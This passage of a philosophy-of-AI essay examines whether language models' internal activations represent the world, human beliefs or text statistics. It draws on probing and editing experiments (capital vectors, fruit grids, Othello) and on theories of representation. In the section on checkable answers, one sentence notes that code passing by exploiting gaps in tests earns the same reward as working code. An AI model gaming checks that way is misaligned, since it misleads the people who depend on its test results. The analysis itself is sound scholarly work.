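An experiment on capital cities comes closer to testing relations. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland and examined which word the network would have predicted if it had stopped at each layer. At layer 18, the top word was "Poland". Layer 19 then added a vector to the activations, and the top word became "Warsaw".

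The researchers saved this vector and inserted it into runs that had nothing to do with capitals. One prompt repeated "table mug free China", which made "China" the likely next word. When they replaced part of the output of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the top prediction changed to "Beijing". They did the same with vectors for putting a word in capital letters and for putting a verb in the past tense.

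| Vector | Right answer ranked first | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the right answer moved up without reaching the top. On average, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third. Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures involved countries that the training text rarely mentions, so the network only weakly associated them with their capitals. The way the tokenizer splits names also caused errors, as when the vector turned Armenia into Vienna.

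The vector came from a single question about Poland, so its success with other countries suggests that many capitals lie in roughly the same direction from their countries, and that the output depends on this. This is some evidence that the network is sensitive to relations. Williams goes further and imagines a network that computes the difference between "France" and "Paris" and then applies it to "Poland", though he admits this is speculation.

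The experiment doesn't show that the network normally works this way, even for capitals, because a researcher added Poland's vector. On an ordinary question about Armenia, the network may add a different one. Researchers could check this by asking for the capital directly in each failed case. Wherever the network answers correctly, it must be using something other than the shared vector.

Merullo and colleagues found no sign that the network uses this method for relations that are not one-to-one, and the method seemed to play no part when the answer was already in the prompt. Evidence that a network uses one relation among its activations is therefore weak evidence that it uses others, such as distances on a map.

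### A grid that exists only in the prompt

Researchers would ideally compare a network that has a structure and uses it with one that has the same structure but doesn't use it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues came close to this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026). In one version of the task, they assigned 16 fruits to the squares of a hidden four-by-four grid. The model read a random walk around the grid as a list of 48 to 80 fruits. The list showed only which fruits were neighbours. The prompt then gave several pairs in which the second fruit was two squares to the right of the first, and the model had to complete a new pair.

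Michael Lepori and colleagues had already found that language models form a representation of the grid from such a walk but still fail at the task. Matsutani and colleagues added up to 32 worked examples to the prompt, each with its own walk, its own solved pairs and a new arrangement of the fruits. They tested three Qwen models on five types of grid, with 300 questions for each. Accuracy improved in every case, but probes predicted which fruits were neighbours about equally well with or without the examples. The examples did move the grid's representation into different directions in activation space.

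To test whether the models used the grid, the researchers repeatedly erased the directions their probes relied on. As a control, they erased an equal number of random directions, with changes of the same size. The table shows how much each edit reduced the log probability of the correct answer, averaged over the five types of grid. A reduction of 0.1 means the probability fell by about 10 per cent.

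| Model | Grid erased, no examples | Random erased, no examples | Grid erased, 16 examples | Random erased, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

Erasing the grid became more harmful relative to random erasure in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the change was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that worked examples lead the models to use the grid more, though still only partially.

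However, the change comes almost entirely from the control, random erasure. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the harm from erasing the grid stayed about the same (0.085 without examples and 0.083 with 16), while the harm from random erasure fell from 0.176 to 0.062. This could still be a sign that the models use the grid, if worked examples make them more robust to edits in general but not to losing the grid. But without examples, random erasure did more harm than erasing the grid in 14 of the 15 combinations, so it was not a neutral baseline. Only the largest model shows the hoped-for pattern, in which the grid matters very little without examples and clearly more with them.

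The models also gain accuracy by elimination. On the four-by-four grid, no fruit can appear in more than one pair, so six solved pairs and the fruit in the question rule out 13 of the 16 fruits. The worked examples teach the models to pick one of the remaining three. When the researchers shuffled the final walk, which removed the information about neighbours, the Qwen models did nearly as well. Even so, when the models picked one of the three remaining fruits, they were right more often than chance. Shuffling clearly hurt three closed models, including GPT-6.1-Terra, which scored above 80 per cent with 32 worked examples and an intact walk. The closed models must therefore use the order of the walk, but the erasure test covered only open models, so it is unknown whether the closed models rely on a similar representation of the grid.

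### What an edit can show

When researchers flip a disc in the Othello network's activations and its predicted moves change to fit, they have good evidence that the later layers use the state of that square. But the edit changes the state of only one square, so it isn't evidence that the layers use the saddle-shaped arrangement of squares that Lee and colleagues found when they plotted their probe. The network could learn separately which squares form a line, and the arrangement could then have no effect on its predictions.

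Comparing two cities would be a better test for a map. Suppose a network correctly answers that Oslo is further north than Lisbon. A researcher could edit the activations to move both cities north by the same amount, which should leave the answer unchanged, and then move only Lisbon until it is north of Oslo, which should reverse the answer. The first edit might change the answer if the network classified each city separately, for example by whether its location counted as "northern", and the second would not change the answer if the network had memorised it. Passing both tests on many pairs would be good evidence that the network is sensitive to relative position.

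Editing a network's activations can push them outside their usual range, which can make the network seem to use a structure when it doesn't, or the reverse. In Othello, the predicted moves fit the edited board even when no legal game could reach it, which is hard to explain unless the network uses the board. When an edit only makes the output worse, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment on completing sentences, it may have produced activations that the later layers cannot process. Edits are therefore most informative when researchers can predict a specific new answer and not just a worse one.

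An edit that has no effect also proves little. A network may hold the same information in several places, so later layers can make up for what the researcher erased. After a single edit, a structure that the network uses but can do without may therefore look the same as one it never uses. Matsutani and colleagues repeated their erasure up to 20 times partly for this reason.

### Whether the present evidence is enough

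Some philosophers think that language models already meet reasonable standards for representation. Yetman proposes that a state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman argues that some of what language models do meets these conditions, because the main rival explanation, memorisation and table look-up, can't explain some key cases.

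Yetman deliberately requires robustness rather than success. A person who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map of Toronto. This is a fair objection to defining representation by success alone. But the match between map and city still matters, because the person goes wrong in such a predictable way only if the map is accurate. Williams's second question could therefore be whether the system's behaviour, successful or not, depends on the match.

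In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy a central condition of each leading theory of mental representation. They argue, among other things, that the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, and mirror the structure of what they represent. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

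For a theory based on exploitation, however, a single structure has to meet all of these conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence of structure comes from studies of colour and direction, but one of their main examples of an informative internal state is the Othello board. Edits to a network's Othello board do not show that any network uses its arrangement of colour words.

The optimists have strong evidence from board games but much weaker evidence from geography, where the clearest targeted edit moved the scores towards South America without changing the answer. Even an edit that changed the answer would not show what the activations represent, a question Yetman's account does not try to settle. Moving Tokyo's activations towards those of Buenos Aires brings them closer to a place in Argentina, but also closer to the names that people mention when writing about Argentina.

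## Whether the representation is about the world or about text

The statistics of text partly reflect the world it describes. Seasonal words cluster around particular months because of the seasons, and word order can follow the order of events, as in Caesar's "Veni, vidi, vici" ("I came, I saw, I conquered"), an example from *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). Static embeddings show how much geography these statistics contain. Activations that match the world will therefore usually match the statistics of text too, so a match with the world does not settle which of the two they represent.

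### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, which for a language model means text, has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it notices which signals tend to follow which. It later cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers as the other probably would have. Its replies may seem sensible, but the octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

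They also expected the octopus to fail to answer some questions, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the islanders might never notice the change. But the argument about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus getting caught, because even perfect replies might mean something only to the person who reads them.

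Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers the octopus argument by appealing to structural similarity. Language models arrange words in similar ways across languages, so researchers can align the vectors for two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Researchers have also found simple mappings between language models and vision models. An octopus that could see the islands might match signals to objects in a similar way, by looking for the pairing that best preserved the relations among them. Søgaard thinks Newman's objection fails because the relation among the vectors is fixed in advance, as cosine distance, so nobody can invent a new one to make the match work.

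This is a good reply to the claim that text gives no clue to what words refer to. But the best pairing may not be unique. The walker's row of five positions looks the same from either end, so an octopus with only a list of moves and a view of the row could not tell which signal meant "left". A real vocabulary probably has fewer such symmetries.

A bigger problem is that alignment only shows what somebody could do with the vectors. A bilingual dictionary connects text with text. A mapping to images gets closer to the world, but it doesn't show that the vectors were about visible things before the mapping was made. Søgaard says the evidence supports "weak" referential semantics, a relation between words and some representation of the world. He also thinks structure explains the reference of some words better than others. It might determine what colour words refer to, but a person's name refers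 to that person because of a chain of speakers going back to the naming.

Søgaard adds that language models perform better when their structure is more similar to that of other languages or of knowledge bases. But a model that captured the statistics of text more accurately would probably improve in both performance and similarity, so this doesn't show that matching the world improves performance.

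### A capital that moves

Williams separates the two possible targets, the world and text, by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while the news hardly spreads, and most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", as does a language model that nobody has retrained. Although nothing inside the model has changed, its answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

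Williams follows Shea in deciding which task a system performs by looking at its history of selection, which for a language model is its training. This kind of history makes a frog's neural state about flies rather than bees.

Next-token training makes whatever the text contains more probable, including falsehoods, so its standard of success is likely text.

In a later stage of training, developers use human ratings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour honest and helpful answers, this stage selects answers partly for their meaning and truth. Williams concludes that it can give a model a task that includes tracking the truth, which next-token training alone does not.

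A system's overall task doesn't settle what its internal states represent. A model trained only to predict text might use the true capitals of countries as an intermediate step. If a passage about Australia seemed to be written by someone who knew little geography, the model could start from "Canberra" and shift its prediction towards "Sydney". The output would be false, but the internal state would be accurate and the prediction successful. Conversely, a chatbot might give true answers using only associations between words.

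### Strengthening one match at a time

The comparison of edits that Williams recommends for maps could also distinguish these possibilities. One edit would bring a layer's activations closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals, and the other would bring them closer to word statistics. The edit that helped the model more would suggest which correspondence the model exploits. The experiment requires cases where the statistics and the facts disagree. For example, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja.

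What "helped" means would depend on how the model was trained. Researchers would check whether a model trained only to predict text now predicted it better, and whether one trained further on human judgements now gave more accurate answers. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues, who edited the locations of cities in two models, scored them on naming the right country. Both models had been trained only to predict text, so by his reasoning this was the wrong measure.

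The experiment would be a good test of simple co-occurrence, but text also contains subtler statistical patterns. Writers may mention Sydney more often than Canberra overall and still nearly always write "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is". If moving Australia's activations towards Canberra improved a model's predictions, the model might be using either the facts or this more specific pattern in text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that models given tasks resembling invented languages used a pattern more abstract than simple co-occurrence, but it describes that pattern, too, as a statistical pattern in natural language.

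In a stricter version, researchers could train a small model on texts they had written about an invented country. Most direct statements about which of two towns is further north would be false, but the descriptions of journeys would fit only the true layout. If one layer arranged the towns correctly, and edits that made the arrangement more accurate improved predictions about new journeys, the result would be hard to explain by the most common statements about the towns. The model would still have learned the layout through text, but people also learn the layout of distant countries that way.

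### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories explain representation by function. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* reports that most of their defenders think function depends on history, as Williams does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a language model's internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must have kept the state because it carries that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, even though the model gets the information through other people's writing. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned about it from others.

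They rely mainly on training for factual accuracy to meet the second condition. This training keeps the states that help a model give true answers, and it keeps them because they carry information about the facts. More tentatively, they argue that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. People can express the same fact in a vast number of sentences, so a model with limited capacity does better to store the fact than to memorise the sentences.

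That argument explains why a model would store one piece of information about Poland's capital instead of thousands of sentences. It gives less reason to think the information is about Poland rather than about what people write about Poland. If Poland moved its capital and the model kept training on texts that named Warsaw, it would do better by tracking the texts than by tracking the actual capital.

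*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to reach a much more sceptical conclusion. It argues that the activations of models trained only on text prediction represent co-occurrence statistics, and that further training shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in judgements of the models' outputs.

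The moved capital shows why beliefs and facts can be different targets. If the people who judge a model's answers haven't heard about the move, they will keep rewarding "Warsaw". Arai and Tsugawa similarly argue that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths. By contrast, a frog that swallows a pebble gets no food, whatever anybody believes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics owes its credibility to animals with functions like feeding and fleeing, and loses its force when applied to systems whose connection to the world comes from human raters.

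This is a serious objection to the claim that human feedback selects for truth. But it's not obvious why the explanation should stop at human beliefs. The raters affect the language model only through the reward model, and where the reward model predicts a rater's preference wrongly, training follows the reward model. By the same reasoning, then, the language model would represent the reward model's scores. To avoid this, one could say that the scores matter because they usually match the raters' judgements. But the raters' judgements of accuracy presumably matter to developers because they usually match the facts. A pupil's marks in geography also depend on what the teacher believes, and few people would conclude that the pupil has learned only about the teacher's beliefs. (The pupil can also look out of the window, of course, which a model trained on text can't.)

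The ICML paper also argues that, at least for understanding, a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it. If so, someone who doubts that language models represent the world can still accept that they answer questions about it very well.

### Identical models with different histories

On an account based on history, two identical models can differ in whether they refer to the world. Søgaard imagines a model that already converses so well that training on human feedback leaves every weight unchanged. If only models trained on feedback can refer to the world, the model refers after this training but not before. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people then copied both versions and shared them online, some of the identical copies would refer to the world while others wouldn't.

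Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two networks with the same weights can differ in what they represent. They imagine a model trained only on text prediction that ends up, by coincidence, with the same weights as a fully trained chatbot. Any internal states that owed their content to human feedback in the chatbot would lack that content in the text-only model. A network whose random starting weights happened to equal the chatbot's would represent nothing, because it would have no history to determine which of its outputs were errors.

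This is less strange than Søgaard suggests. Photographs of identical twins can be indistinguishable and still show different people, because a different twin stood in front of the camera. But it limits what experiments can establish. Williams's proposed edits would have the same effects on two identical models, so researchers would need to know the models' histories to decide which effects counted as improvements.

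Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that human feedback could make the difference between referring to the world and not referring to it, because it is a fairly marginal procedure and models were already impressive before this stage of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and what its states are about are separate questions, since many simple animals represent things in their surroundings and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without representing anything.

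### Answers that a program can check

Developers now commonly train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with known results and code that has to pass tests. Human beliefs have much less influence on this kind of training. Code that crashes fails the test, even if every human reviewer would have approved it. Training can therefore favour internal states that track what the code really does.

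How far this changes the verdict depends on what the program checks. The result of a code test depends on what the code does when a computer runs it. But for a question about the capital of Poland, the checker would compare the model's answer with a stored one, and if the capital changed, it would keep rewarding "Warsaw" until somebody updated the file. The ICML paper's conclusion about human beliefs therefore looks too strong for code and mathematics, but checkable answers add little to the case that language models represent cities. Even with code, the target isn't completely secure, because code that passes by exploiting a gap in the tests gets the same reward as code that works.

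Training that depends on physical results would give a stronger reason to think that a model's states are about the world. In a 2026 summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these models on combinations of images, language and movements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think training preserves some internal states because they help the robot choose actions with the right results. Attaching an already trained language model to a robot would not have this effect, because the robot's successes and failures would not change the model. Adding images to the training data isn't enough either, since a model might learn only which images go with which captions.

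### Appropriate text as the target

Ruyant tries the main accounts of representation in turn and concludes that a whole language model represents appropriate texts. If similarity determines the target, he argues, a language model resembles, at best, a mixture of linguistic rules, facts, habits and its makers' aims. This mixture is broader than the natural candidate, the structure of a language such as English. Language models do seem to capture a lot of grammar, but they also contain facts that nobody needs to know to speak English, such as that astronomers removed Pluto from the list of planets in 2006.

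On an account like Giere's, users would have to specify the respects in which they claim the model is similar to its target. Ruyant thinks language models are too opaque for that. Engineers can use a scale model of San Francisco Bay without knowing the exact laws of fluid flow, but they know that the flow of water in the model should match the flow in the bay. Users of a language model have no comparable idea of what its billions of weights should match.

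The remaining accounts start from how people interpret the inputs and outputs. When a model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", the output could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. Ruyant thinks it stands for the word, partly because of how tokens work and partly because of norms of use. On his view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction in which the user learns how an imagined conversation would go. The fiction can become real, much as an engineer's imagined bridge does when people build it. This happens, for example, when somebody sends an email that a model drafted.

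Ruyant's argument from tokens is the easiest part to test. Fragments such as "ired" don't stand for parts of things in the world, but neither do the letters in "planet", and the written word still refers to planets. Ruyant considers whether such fragments make language models represent the world slightly wrongly, but objects that the fragments would then contribute nothing to a model's correct functioning. Letters are a counterexample, since they contribute by distinguishing words. The argument also has little bearing on activations, because a network's layers combine the fragments of a name.

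His argument from norms is stronger. Developers choose which texts are good enough to train on, often by comparing them with trusted sources such as Wikipedia, and remove texts that contain insults or sexual terms. They then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. These choices do look like norms for producing text.

However, Ruyant says that a text must meet factual constraints, among others, to be appropriate. If an appropriate answer must be true, then "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" stops being appropriate when the capital moves, whether or not anyone has noticed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that made-up facts are not a defect, which he bases on the view that language models aren't designed to be accurate about the external world. The claim is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but much less plausible for one whose developers reward honesty. Ruyant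 could reply that truth is a requirement on the text and the model still represents the text, just as a style guide that requires accurate quotations is about writing, not about the people quoted. That would save his conclusion, but the developers would still have to count false answers as errors.

### What counts as an error

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an online forum, discusses a network with an activation vector for "horse" that sometimes activates when it shouldn't. Each proposed target has its own standard for what counts as such an error. The table applies these standards to "Warsaw" after the capital has moved but before the news has spread.

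| Proposed target | Is "Warsaw" an error? | What makes something an error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of text | No | It doesn't match what people tend to write |
| Human beliefs | No | It doesn't match what people believe |
| The capital itself | Yes | It doesn't match the facts |
| Appropriate text (for the whole model) | Only if the norms require truth | It breaks the norms for the model's text |

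Chatbots sometimes invent facts, for example by citing a book that doesn't exist. If a model's states represent the statistics of text, they may still be accurate, because the invented title may be the sort that usually appears in such a sentence, but if they represent which books exist, the model has made a mistake. Arai and Tsugawa treat such inventions as consistent with their view that language models don't represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these inventions are equally consistent with models representing the world, since a state that training selected for tracking facts can still get some of them wrong.

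Counting false answers will not resolve this disagreement, because a false answer might come from an inaccurate internal state or from an accurate one that the model didn't use. Williams's example of the second case is a model imitating somebody who is bad at geography. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to examine the activations as well as the answer.

### A game without a board

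Board games seem to avoid most of these problems. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the Othello network as their main evidence that text prediction can select for states about something other than text. They argue that the accuracy of its board representation depends on the actual state of the game. Activations that encode a disc as "mine" when it belongs to the opponent are wrong by the rules of Othello.

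The ICML paper's claim that text prediction produces only representations of co-occurrence is least convincing here. Simple statistics about which moves occur together would not explain how the network tracks the four central squares, whose names never appear in its data, or why edits work even for boards that no legal game could produce.

But the "actual state of the game" is an unusual target. For the random games, a program chose the moves, and nobody placed a disc on a physical board. The position is an abstract object that the rules and the list of moves completely determine. The list therefore can't be out of date, as texts about Poland would be after the unreported move to Kraków.

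The position is also hard to separate from facts about the text. As Myhill and Nerode's theorem suggests, a position is little more than a set of facts about which moves may follow. We would therefore count mostly the same errors whether we claimed that the network represents the board or that it represents what may come next. The two claims differ on a full board, where no further move is possible but the colours of the discs still determine who won.

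Games between people could provide a better test, because the players may have used a real board and recorded the game incorrectly. Suppose a player writes down the wrong square for one move. Some later moves may then be legal on the real board but illegal on the board the record implies. Researchers could give a network this record and use a probe to follow the position in its activations. If the probe kept finding the position implied by the record, the network would be tracking the record. If later moves caused the activations to switch to the position on the real board, the network would be tracking the game itself. Training only on perfect records would not encourage this switch, so the training games would need to contain such mistakes too.
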